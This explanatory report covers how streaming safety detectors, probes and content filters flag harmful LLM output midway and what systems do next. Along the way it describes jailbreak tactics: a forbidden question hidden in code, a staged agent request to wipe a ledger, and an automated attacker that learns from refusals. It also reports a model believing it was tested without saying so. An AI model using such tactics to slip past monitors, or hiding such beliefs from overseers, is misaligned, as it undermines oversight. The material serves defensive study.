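# What an AI model should do when harmful output is detected partway through a response

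## What the alarm is and what it interrupts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, writes a response one small piece at a time. Several companies that run these models also run a detector, which checks the response as the model writes it and raises an alarm if the text seems to be turning harmful. By then the response is partly written, and the user may have read some of it. The developer has to decide beforehand what happens next. The text can stop, the model can go back and refuse, or a person can take over. These choices have quite different effects on the user, on anyone attacking the system, and on any work the model was doing.

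Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the labels on cleaning products warn against mixing them. The answer starts with safety advice that could appear in a school textbook. It explains that some combinations give off toxic gas, and tells the student to keep the products apart, open a window, and leave the room if their eyes start to sting. It then moves on to which combination gives off the most gas, and is heading toward amounts and conditions. This later part would help someone who wanted to hurt people, but it is hard to identify the sentence where the answer became harmful.

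### How a response gets written

The model writes its response in pieces called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it processes the user's message and everything it has written so far, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for developers, shows a joke as it is streamed, with "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and "atoms" arriving separately.

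In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write the user's message as $x$ and the response as $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. At step $t$, a detector receives $x$ and the response up to and including $y_t$. It returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The detector can't use later tokens because the model hasn't generated them yet.

However, the model's internal state can hold some hints about where a text is going before the text shows it. Between the words it reads and the words it writes, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic, 2026). For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examined these numbers while Claude wrote rhyming couplets. Before Claude began a line, they found that its activations already represented a candidate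 rhyme word for the end of that line. When they suppressed that word, Claude wrote a line with a different ending.

Whether the user sees the drift depends on how the provider delivers the response. By default, OpenAI's service generates the whole output before sending it. Because long answers take time, developers can turn on streaming, which shows the user each piece as soon as the model produces it. Streaming creates what *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) calls an exposure window, a period when unsafe text may reach the screen before any check has finished. A provider can narrow the window by holding each token until the detector has scored it, though this slows the response slightly. Holding tokens cannot retract the earlier ones, which passed their checks and which the student has already read.

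An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send email. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a program and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs that program. A detector can watch tool calls too, because they are part of the same stream as ordinary text. But once the software has run one, something outside the conversation has changed.

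### Why a harmless opening can turn

The simplest reason is that the same opening can lead to many endings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, considers two responses that share a harmless beginning, only one of which later becomes harmful. A detector that learned to treat everything in the harmful response as bad and everything in the other as good would give the shared beginning a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless in both. The student's first few sentences should therefore get a low score, even if the answer later goes wrong.

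Attackers also arrange for the harm to surface late. Cunningham and colleagues describe people who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a block of code and asked the model to reassemble and answer it. A check on the incoming message finds only code, but the question often becomes detectable once the model starts to reassemble it in its reply.

In agent work, the user may reach the harmful request in stages. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at Reflection AI and shows its results on a simulated session that looks like the routine retirement of a billing system. The user first asks the agent to check which machines it can reach and list what is there. Six tool calls later, the user asks it to overwrite the accounting ledger with random data so that nobody can recover it. The detector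 raises no alarm on the first request, but it does on the second and on the model's reasoning and command that follow.

Most harmful responses in ordinary chat probably don't turn harmful late. Kavumba and colleagues tested detectors on 813 unsafe responses in which human annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began, and in 91% of them it was the first sentence. We would expect this from a benchmark of direct answers to harmful requests. Agent sessions leave far more room for harm to begin partway through, since the median session in the test data of Alfano and colleagues is about 19,000 tokens long.

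An alarm can mean that the text is already harmful or that it is about to become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues call the first approach boundary detection and argue for the second, forecasting. Their detector estimates the expected harmfulness of the ways a response might continue from its current point. To train it, they had four language models each write four continuations of every partial response, scored all sixteen with an existing safety classifier, and used the average score as the target. On the chemistry answer, a boundary detector would wait for the first dangerous detail, while a forecaster could fire at "the combination that produces the most gas is", before the student has learned anything harmful. But a forecaster sometimes interrupts a response that would never have become harmful.

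### Where the alarm comes from

An alarm can come from the model itself, from a small classifier that reads the model's activations, or from a separate classifier that reads the model's text.

In the first case, the model's own computation, without a separate detector, identifies an answer it should not be giving and changes course. Anthropic traced one instance in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, after a word puzzle had tricked it into starting to give dangerous instructions. Features that favour grammar and consistency kept the model going to the end of its sentence, and it refused only in the next one. Anthropic found that this can happen even when the model has already detected that it should refuse. This is a single case study, but it shows that a refusal can come at least a few words after the detection.

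*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) offers more systematic evidence from RECAP, a method for training models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers planted a flawed opening in the model's reasoning and recorded where the model first stopped to reconsider. In 68.9% of cases, the model first reconsidered after the first quarter of the reasoning it added, and in 12.0% it did so in the final quarter. So training can produce correction well into a response, at least in reasoning that precedes the answer. It is harder to know whether a model corrects itself as readily in text the user is already reading.

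A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its words. It takes little extra computation because the monitored model has computed the activations anyway, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out for Google's models. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that scores every token. They want a dangerous request to set it off, but if the model then refuses or gives harmless help, the score should drop so that the response can go on. It should rise again if harm begins later.

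The remaining source is a separate model that reads the text. Such models usually checked a response after it was complete. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) instead describes a monitor that runs during generation and stops harmful output midway. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another such classifier, which classifies each token as it arrives. Providers also combine the sources. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the decision depends on both scores.

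The source of the alarm determines who can respond. When the model itself recognizes the harm, it can write something different. A probe or text classifier produces a number that goes to the software running the model, and the model typically never receives it. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding the classifier's signal into the model's choice of tokens as future work. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the same division for developers who build on Claude. If the model declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. If a classifier steps in, the stream ends with a code that marks a refusal. In the guide's example, the response ends after "Hello..".

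When outside software stops a model partway through a response, the model cannot finish its sentence or explain why it stopped, because it is no longer running. To get an explanation, the software would have to start the model again with new instructions.

### Why partway is different from the start

A detector that checks only the user's message runs on the complete message. If it fires, the user has seen no answer and the model has done nothing. When a detector fires partway through a response, the response is incomplete, the user may have already read some of it, and the model may have already taken actions.

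The reader may already have seen some of the text. Software can clear the screen, but the student remembers what was on it and may have copied it. This is mostly good here, because the opening was sound safety advice and deleting it would leave the student less informed. If the alarm came a sentence late, deleting the text removes evidence of the harm but doesn't undo it.

Actions may already have taken effect. An agent moving a company's files that stops after deleting the old copies but before checking the new ones may have done more damage than one that finished or never began. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task where possible, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation beforehand rather than walk out in the middle of it. This is good advice for doubts that arise early,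 but it is not much help in the billing case above, where the request that revealed the problem came after the agent had started work.

The alarm may also be wrong because the text is unfinished. Wang and colleagues give the example of "how to overdose", a phrase that a detector may block at its last word even in a passage about preventing overdoses. Similarly, in the student's answer, "The most dangerous combination is" could lead to a recipe, or to "the one people make by accident, so store these two on different shelves". False alarms do happen in practice, and Anthropic says in a help page covering its Claude Fable 5.2 model that it is working to reduce them. Cunningham and colleagues note that in streaming use a single flag blocks everything after it, so a false alarm affects more than the sentence that triggered it.

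### Five responses and four ways to judge them

Developers have broadly five things they can do when the alarm fires. In the chemistry case they look like this:

- Halt: generation ends at once, and the student is left with a safety lesson that breaks off in the middle of a sentence.
- Gibberish: the answer dissolves into meaningless text as it nears the dangerous part, because of training of the kind that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, which disrupts the model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful output.
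- Refusal with explanation: the model drops the dangerous part and tells the student that it will explain the hazard but not how to produce the gas.
- Redirection: the student gets a safer answer instead, either from the same model or from a less capable one, as when a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5 and the request goes to Opus 5, an arrangement set out in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.
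- Escalation: the system passes the decision, or a report of what happened, to a human.

Real systems combine these responses. Anthropic's developer guide, for instance, describes a halt and then recommends retrying the request on another Claude model, so the halt is the first step of a redirection. The gibberish response needs no alarm in the usual sense, because the model's weights both detect the harmful output and produce the gibberish.

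One test of these responses is whether they preserve the user's trust. The student asked a reasonable question and will judge the system by how it behaves when it stops. *Claude's Constitution* counts it as a fault to give a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why, and asks Claude to say when it is not helping, even if it doesn't give its reasons. Redirecting the student without saying so would fail that standard, however good the replacement answer.

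Attackers can also learn from where a response stops, then rephrase and try again. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that observes the target model's behaviour, adapts to its refusals and can return to an earlier point in the session to try another approach. It broke the model's defences on 84 of 100 harmful goals, within 256 queries per goal. The experiment shows that persistence with feedback can be effective, but it does not isolate how much of the attacker's success came from reading refusals.

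Another consideration is whether a task can safely be left unfinished. This hardly matters for the student, who loses a paragraph at most, but it may matter more than anything else for an agent halfway through moving files.

Finally, a developer must be able to train the behaviour into the system and test that it works. An outside halt requires no training of the model, so the developer mostly has to test the detector. A model that goes back and refuses has to learn when to do so and how much to discard, and the developer has to check that it doesn't also start abandoning harmless answers. These criteria will often conflict for a single response. For example, the explanation that keeps an honest student's trust also shows an attacker which part of the request to disguise.

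## Deciding whether the alarm is reliable enough to act on

Before choosing what to do when an alarm fires, a developer needs to know what share of alarms are correct and how much text reaches the screen before the system can act. A false alarm interrupts someone who did nothing wrong, and a late alarm stops a response the user has mostly read.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model writes one million responses and 100 of them are harmful. The detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of alarms are true.

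This happens because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, and even a tiny error rate on such a large group produces a lot of errors. If a fraction $h$ of responses is harmful, and the detector catches a fraction $c$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{hc}{hc + (1-h)f}$$

The developer can improve $c$ and $f$ but has little control over $h$, which strongly affects how often an alarm is right. If one response in 100 were harmful, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be right. So an alarm on an account that has asked for dangerous things several times deserves more weight than the same alarm on the chemistry student's first question.

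A second check can make up for a low $h$. Suppose it runs only on flagged responses and confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 90% of the final alarms are right. But the system now misses about 10 of the 100 harmful responses instead of 5. The second check runs on only about 1,100 responses in a million, so the developer can use a slow, expensive one.

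The 90% figure assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which may not be true. If both learned from similar examples, the words "the most dangerous combination" could set off both, whatever came next. If the second check passed 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 300 would remain, and only 23% of the final alarms would be right.

Wang and colleagues' FreoStream system uses a second check to reduce false alarms. When its token-level detector flags a token, a second module predicts a summary of the rest of the response, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Adding the reasoning step reduced the share of sensitive but harmless cases wrongly blocked from an average of 28.7% to 7.2% across four test sets, while the attack success rate rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

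That is a large improvement, but it removed about three quarters of the wrongful blocks, well short of 99%. If a second check removed three quarters of the 1,000 false alarms in the example, 250 would remain, and about 26% of the final alarms would be right. FreoStream's second module is the same model as its first, plus a small trained add-on, so the two may well make some of the same mistakes.

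Checks that read different things should have fewer mistakes in common. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Scores from a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

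### What an alarm justifies at 9% and at 90%

If 9% of alarms are right, a developer who acts on all of them interrupts between 10 and 11 harmless responses for each harmful one. Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes. Let $H$ be the cost of letting a harmful response continue, $C$ the cost of interrupting a harmless one, and $p$ the share of alarms that are right. Acting on an alarm makes sense when

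$$pH > (1-p)C$$

$H$ has to be more than about 10.5 times $C$ at 9%, but only more than a ninth of $C$ at 90%.

The possible responses differ a lot in $C$. The user doesn't notice a second check, and withholding the next few words while it runs causes a short pause. If the system switches to a less capable model, the student still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Halting leaves the student with half a safety lesson, and gibberish is probably worse because it looks like a malfunction. Escalation takes a reviewer's time and may expose a private conversation to a stranger.

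| Share of alarms that are right | Harmless responses affected per harmful one | Reasonable responses at ordinary stakes |
|---|---|---|
| About 9% | 10.5 | Run a second check, hold back the next words, or switch to a model that still answers |
| About 26% | 2.8 | Any of the above, or leave out the dangerous part and explain why |
| About 90% | 0.1 | Halt, refuse the whole request, or send the case to a human |

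Higher stakes change these answers. When the harm could be a biological weapon, an alarm that is right only 9% of the time may justify a halt. For an agent halfway through moving a company's files, $C$ could be far larger than the loss of a paragraph, so the alarm has to be more reliable, or the system has to pause before the next tool call while a better check runs. Even when 90% of alarms are correct, one in ten flagged users is innocent, so a message accusing the user of wrongdoing is hard to defend at any level in the table.

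### Judging each token, each sentence or the likely ending

A detector that runs during generation checks the same response many times, and each check can raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens and these errors were independent, it would interrupt 63% of harmless 1,000-token responses. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token, per response or per session.

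Designers reduce false alarms by requiring more than one bad token. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger it. Kavumba and colleagues counted a response as flagged only after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

Another option is to wait for the end of the sentence. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks everything written so far each time the model finishes a sentence. They trained it on responses cut off at sentence ends, with extra examples from around the first harmful sentence. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. On the same tests, the token-level version of Qwen3Guard caught about 70% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 9.3% of safe ones, on average.

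Classifiers built for finished responses can do very badly on unfinished ones, so a developer can't simply take one that works well on finished responses and run it earlier. Yu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, on partial responses that included written-out reasoning, and it flagged 59% of the safe ones at some point.

Token-level detectors can also fire too early. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, and found that two leading token-level detectors tended to fire well before it. The paper attributes this to training on token-by-token labels, which can teach a detector to react to single words. Its alternative method needs no such labels. It starts from a classifier built for finished responses and uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to find the features that differ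 most between safe and unsafe examples. It then adds up the activity of about 32 of these features at each token. The method's alarms came close to the marked positions.

Most safety datasets only label whole responses as harmful or harmless. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained their detector to treat every token of a harmful response as harmful. On one test set, it made 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful responses. They then gradually shifted the labels toward the points where the detector's own score had risen during earlier training. False alarms fell to 38, but misses rose to 31. This is usually a good trade when there are 10,000 harmless responses for every harmful one, but it may not be if each miss could be catastrophic.

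An early alarm may be a correct forecast rather than a mistake. StreamGuard, the forecasting detector of Kavumba and colleagues, fired on time in 92.6% of unsafe responses, meaning by the end of the sentence where the harm began. It fired late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The largest token-level Qwen3Guard, a boundary detector, fired on time in 89.9% and never in 7.9%.

A forecaster might also interrupt more harmless answers. Kavumba and colleagues tested this on safe answers worded like harmful ones. Their largest model wrongly flagged 4.5% of them, compared with 4.6% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Among the mid-sized models, the forecaster did worse, at 6.0% compared with 4.9%. So at the largest size, forecasting caught more harm without a clear rise in false alarms, but smaller forecasters may raise more false alarms.

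These numbers are a weak basis for choosing the best detector, because each paper reports its own detector ahead, sometimes on test data that its own team built. Wei and colleagues also tested SentGuard, and on one test set they had it check every ten tokens instead of at sentence ends. Its F1, a score that combines the share of harm caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.92 on finished responses and 0.83 during streaming. ADTGuard scored 0.94 on both. SentGuard's lower score during streaming may be due more to running a sentence-level detector on fragments than to the detector itself.

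Benchmark false-alarm rates are also much higher than ordinary users would experience, because the safe responses in these benchmarks often deal with sensitive subjects and most real traffic doesn't. At a benchmark rate of 7.41%, the million responses in the earlier example would produce about 74,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 800 would be correct. A developer has to measure the rate on their own traffic before using it to choose a response.

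### How much text gets out before the stop

Suppose the model writes 80 tokens a second and the user sees each one immediately. The detector runs after every 50 tokens and takes 0.3 seconds. In the worst case, the harm starts with the first token after a check. The model then writes 50 tokens before the next check begins and another 24 while that check runs (0.3 × 80), so the user sees up to 74 tokens before the system can stop.

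Seventy-four tokens is around 55 English words, enough to name the combination and give an amount in the chemistry answer. It is also nearly half the average response in Yu and colleagues' timing tests, which was 160 tokens long.

More generally, if the detector runs every $n$ tokens, each check takes $d$ seconds and the model writes $v$ tokens a second, the maximum exposure is

$$n + vd$$

Halving the interval between checks in the example cuts the exposure from 74 tokens to 49, while halving the duration of each check cuts it only to 62. The formula assumes that the detector catches the harm at the first check after it appears. If the alarm requires two unsafe verdicts in a row, the exposure grows by another 50 tokens, to 124. A rule that reduces false alarms can therefore greatly delay true ones unless the checks are close together.

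Sentence-level checks do better here because they are short and frequent. SentGuard's text chunks average about 10 tokens and each check takes 36 milliseconds, so at 80 tokens a second the user would see about 13 tokens before a check finished if text were shown immediately. SentGuard instead holds each chunk back until it passes, so the user never sees a chunk that the detector catches. This adds little delay because the model takes 125 milliseconds to write the next chunk, and the check finishes in that time. Yu and colleagues calculated a total added delay of 36 milliseconds per response at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model had to stop for every check.

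Checking every token before release takes more time. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ADTGuard added 2.33 milliseconds per token, which lengthened a 1,024-token response by about 12%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

A careful second check takes time, and more harmful text may appear before it finishes. FreoStream's second module may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict, and the main model keeps generating in the meantime. If the module took three seconds and the main model generated 80 tokens a second, another 240 tokens would appear. The developer can prevent this by holding back new text from the first alarm until the second check finishes. In the base-rate example, this would delay only about 1,100 responses in a million.

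### Error rates in real systems

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are text classifiers trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. The original 2025 version refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased compute by 23%. In the 2026 successor, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges on to the text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this successor in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. So less than 1% of what the probe passed on led to a final flag, close to the 1% in the worked example.

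The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably makes the improvement in refusals look bigger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the earlier design, and it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system improved on that version more in computation and resistance to attack than in refusals. It needed about 3.5% as much computation, and people paid to attack it found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per attempt.

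These rates count every refusal, whether or not the content was harmful, but they still limit how often the alarm can be right. If 100 responses in a million are harmful and the system flags 500, at most 20% of its flags can be correct. If it flags 0.38% of responses, or 3,800 in a million, at most 2.6% can be. An outsider can calculate this limit from the flag rate and a guess at how common harm is.

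*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, assigns explicit weights to false alarms and missed attacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the most weight because attacks are so rare. The paper studies users' prompts, not the model's responses, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same.

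With that threshold, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of plain attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. If one prompt in 10,000 were a plain attack and the rest were harmless coding prompts, only about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct. An alarm from such a probe needs a second check before the system does anything the user would notice.

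The researchers therefore tried a cascade that allows prompts with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Detectors can also fail on long inputs, which matters most for long agent sessions. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few harmful tokens barely changed the average. The researchers' chosen probe instead uses the highest score from any short window of text, and it missed 3%.

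Alfano and colleagues built the Reflection AI probe for such sessions. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the large language model Kimi K3 to read the text. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But this estimate counts an attack as blocked if the alarm came at any point before the response ended, so a user reading along could have seen almost all of the response before the alarm.

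A newer kind of monitor turns activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a target model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative as training went on.

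Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. A developer should probably treat an alarm from such a monitor the same way, as a reason to run another check or ask a person to look, and not halt a response on the alarm alone. Monitors that read activations may matter more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, because a monitor that reads only text could then miss more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

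When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately accepted many false alarms in biology, and the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic had found in testing that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the earlier formula, $H$ was very large, while $C$ was fairly small for most people because Opus 5 could still answer a blocked request.

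In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. This suggests that most of the earlier alarms were for questions that Anthropic now thinks the model should answer. The announcement gives no figure for how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses, so it is hard to say how the change affected safety.

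Not all of the remaining interruptions are mistakes by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic still deliberately has the classifier block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. The classifier also blocks closely related questions that are very probably harmless. A vaccine researcher who asks a question in these areas loses Fable 5's help whether or not the block counts as a false alarm, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

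## Halting the response

If the detector is reliable enough, or the possible harm serious enough, the developer can have the software stop the response immediately. This takes the provider very little work. Deciding what an application should do with the incomplete answer is harder.

### From the alarm to the last word

When the detector's score crosses its threshold, the software that runs the model stops generating tokens. The provider's server then closes the stream and sends a code giving the reason to the application, which is the website or program the user is using. The application's developer decides whether the unfinished text stays on the screen, disappears, or has a notice added below it.

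The best argument for halting is that it doesn't depend on the model's willingness to refuse. An attacker who has talked the model into answering has no influence over the software that halts the response, so the response ends once the detector fires. Halting is also fast, because the system doesn't have to write anything first. In Anthropic's word-puzzle case, the model finished its dangerous sentence before refusing, and a halt could have cut that sentence short. Finally, halting adds no new text for a detector to check, as a replacement answer would, since that answer might itself contain something harmful.

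All of this follows from how a halt works, but it would take an experiment to show that users are better off after a halt than after a refusal with an explanation. A halt also cuts off any harmless text still to come. If the chemistry answer was going to end with what to do after breathing the fumes, the student never gets those instructions.

### How Claude's interface reports a stop

Developers build on Claude through an API, which lets their programs send Claude a conversation and receive the next response. Every successful response includes a stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven, including "end_turn" when Claude finished naturally, "max_tokens" when it hit a length limit, and "refusal" when a safety classifier stopped the response. In a stream, the stop reason is empty at first and is filled in by a later event, after the text. An application that shows text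 as it arrives therefore gets no signal that a response is incomplete until the text has ended.

A refusal comes with HTTP status 200, the code web servers use for success. Errors, such as an overloaded server, have codes in the 400s and 500s. This makes sense from the provider's side, since the service worked as Anthropic designed it to, but it causes trouble for developers whose software checks only for errors.

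The text of the response contains no message to the user about the stop. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the details that the application receives alongside the text. They include a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation that the application can display, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Both fields are empty when the refusal doesn't fit a named category, so a developer who plans to show the explanation also needs a default message.

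Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output. Before continuing, they must also reset the conversation by removing or rephrasing the user message that led to the refusal, or by clearing the whole history. Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue otherwise, probably because the program resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so the classifier checks the offending part again.

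Anthropic's sample code clears the entire conversation, which is the bluntest of these options. This makes no difference to the student, who has asked only one question. But someone an hour into a conversation about a chemistry course would lose all of it because of one flagged answer, when removing a single exchange might have been enough. That is more work for the developer, who has to keep track of which message triggered the flag, but it seems worth doing in any application where conversations run long.

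Discarding text from the history and removing it from the screen are separate decisions. The application could leave the safety advice on the student's screen and still omit it from the next request. Anthropic's system keeps the partial text in one case, when a developer has arranged for a second Claude model to take over on the same stream. The second model continues from that text. If the application isn't streaming, the system discards the partial text and the second model answers without it.

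### How other providers stop a stream

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run filters on the models they host, and their documentation describes two basic designs. In one, the filter checks each piece of text before the user sees it. In the other, the user sees text immediately and the filter checks it afterward.

Microsoft's Azure service uses the first design by default for OpenAI's models. It buffers text, checks it and releases it in chunks. Customers can switch to an asynchronous filter, which checks text during streaming without holding it back. If this filter finds a violation, it stops the stream with the finish reason "content_filter", but Microsoft guarantees this signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text (*Content filtering*). That is around 170 English words, roughly three times the worst case in the earlier exposure calculation.

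Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", which its filter for copyrighted text should catch. The answer arrives word by word and then stops. The flagged range covers 991 characters and appears to start at the beginning of the answer. Microsoft supplies such ranges so that applications can remove text they have already shown, but this one would cover the whole answer so far rather than a particular line.

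Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, has the same two modes, which Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. The default mode scans each chunk before sending it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones after it finds a problem. It can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, presumably because the user has already received it.

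AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default of one check every 50 characters for agents on Bedrock. A developer who sets a larger interval gets bigger chunks and fewer checks. At the earlier speed of 80 tokens a second, and about four characters to a token, a model writes 50 characters in roughly 0.16 seconds and 1,000 in about three seconds.

Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* gives more detailed reasons, with separate codes for safety, prohibited content, personal information, banned terms and text that may be recited from a source. When a filter blocks streamed output, the content field is empty. According to Google Cloud's guidance on Gemini, if the filter blocks the question, the response has feedback about the prompt and no candidate answer. If it blocks the answer, the response has a candidate with a finish reason but no content. An application that checks only for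 missing text couldn't distinguish these cases, and might tell the student that the question was unacceptable when the filter had blocked the model's answer.

### Holding text back, or taking it back

Developers can reduce users' exposure to harmful output by checking text before displaying it, but this delays the response. If they display text immediately, they also have to decide whether to remove it after the response is stopped.

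| Choice | Delay | Exposure | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold each chunk until it passes | A wait for each check, and text that may arrive in bursts | None of the text that the filter catches | The answer stops after the last approved chunk |
| Show text at once and leave the fragment | None from the filter | Everything written before the stop, including some harmful text | A broken sentence stays on the screen and may pass for a full answer |
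| Show text at once and retract it | None from the filter | The same for anyone reading along | Text the user was reading vanishes |

The delay can push developers toward the less safe design. The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes a troubleshooting page about Azure's slow default streaming, *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*. The page gives a fix that users reported, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. This solves the speed problem, but harmful text can then reach the screen before a check has finished.

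Buffering can probably be fast, though, since SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per response. A developer who can get a detector that fast has little reason to show unchecked text in a public chatbot.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and writing assistants if the application can remove text after a late signal. Microsoft once limited the asynchronous mode to approved customers but has since opened it to everyone, so more developers now have to build the removal step themselves.

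Retraction helps with some kinds of harm more than others. Quickly removing a graphic description of violence protects most of the people who would have scrolled down to it. Retraction does very little when the information itself is dangerous, since an attacker can save the stream as it arrives.

Buffering also makes it easier to decide what to do with the partial response. Everything on the screen has passed a check, so the application can usually leave the student's safety advice in place and add a note that the answer is incomplete. Anthropic recommends such a notice for responses that hit a length limit, and it would be just as useful here. Without one, a reader may think the advice is complete, which could be dangerous if a warning was about to follow.

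The exception is a chunk that passed its check but looks harmful in light of the next one. A list of ingredients might be harmless until the model adds what they make. The developer should then remove the earlier chunk too, which is possible only if the application has recorded where each chunk begins.

### When the stop goes wrong

A refusal is returned as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. A developer could release an application, see an error rate near zero, and not know that one answer in 50 breaks off in the middle. Anthropic advises recording every refusal as a separate event. This also gives the developer the flag rate on their own traffic, which they need to work out how many of the flags could be correct.

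The stop reason isn't always enough to identify a refusal. In Managed Agents, an Anthropic service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", the same code as a normal finish. The details field can also be empty on a refused turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers to count a turn as refused if either field indicates a refusal. Similarly, when a program submits many requests as a batch, a refused request comes back with the result "succeeded".

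Something like this may have happened on Azure. In the forum post *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, Eley (2024) reported that answers began to end early after the asynchronous filter was turned on, with the finish reason "stop", which normally marks a complete answer. The same answers were complete in the default mode. The problem appeared only when the model was searching the user's own data, and the post doesn't establish the cause. Still, an application relying on the finish reason could not have told a fragment from a finished answer.

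Developers can make the same mistake by copying sample code. Anthropic provides a short program that joins the parts of a long response. It prompts Claude to continue after a length limit and treats every other stop reason as the end. A developer who copied it without adding a check for refusals could store the first half of the chemistry answer as a finished one. In the same guide, however, Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason every time.

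A filter can also fail and let a response through unchecked. In 2024, Microsoft's documentation warned that if the filtering system was down or too slow, the request would complete without filtering. The application would have to check the response for an error message to detect this. For a service where missing harmful output could be serious, the developer should probably treat that error as if the filter had flagged the response, and withhold it.

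When a classifier stops Claude before it produces any output, or a filter empties the content field on Google's service, an application that only prints the response text shows a blank screen. The user can't tell whether the model refused, the network failed or the program crashed.

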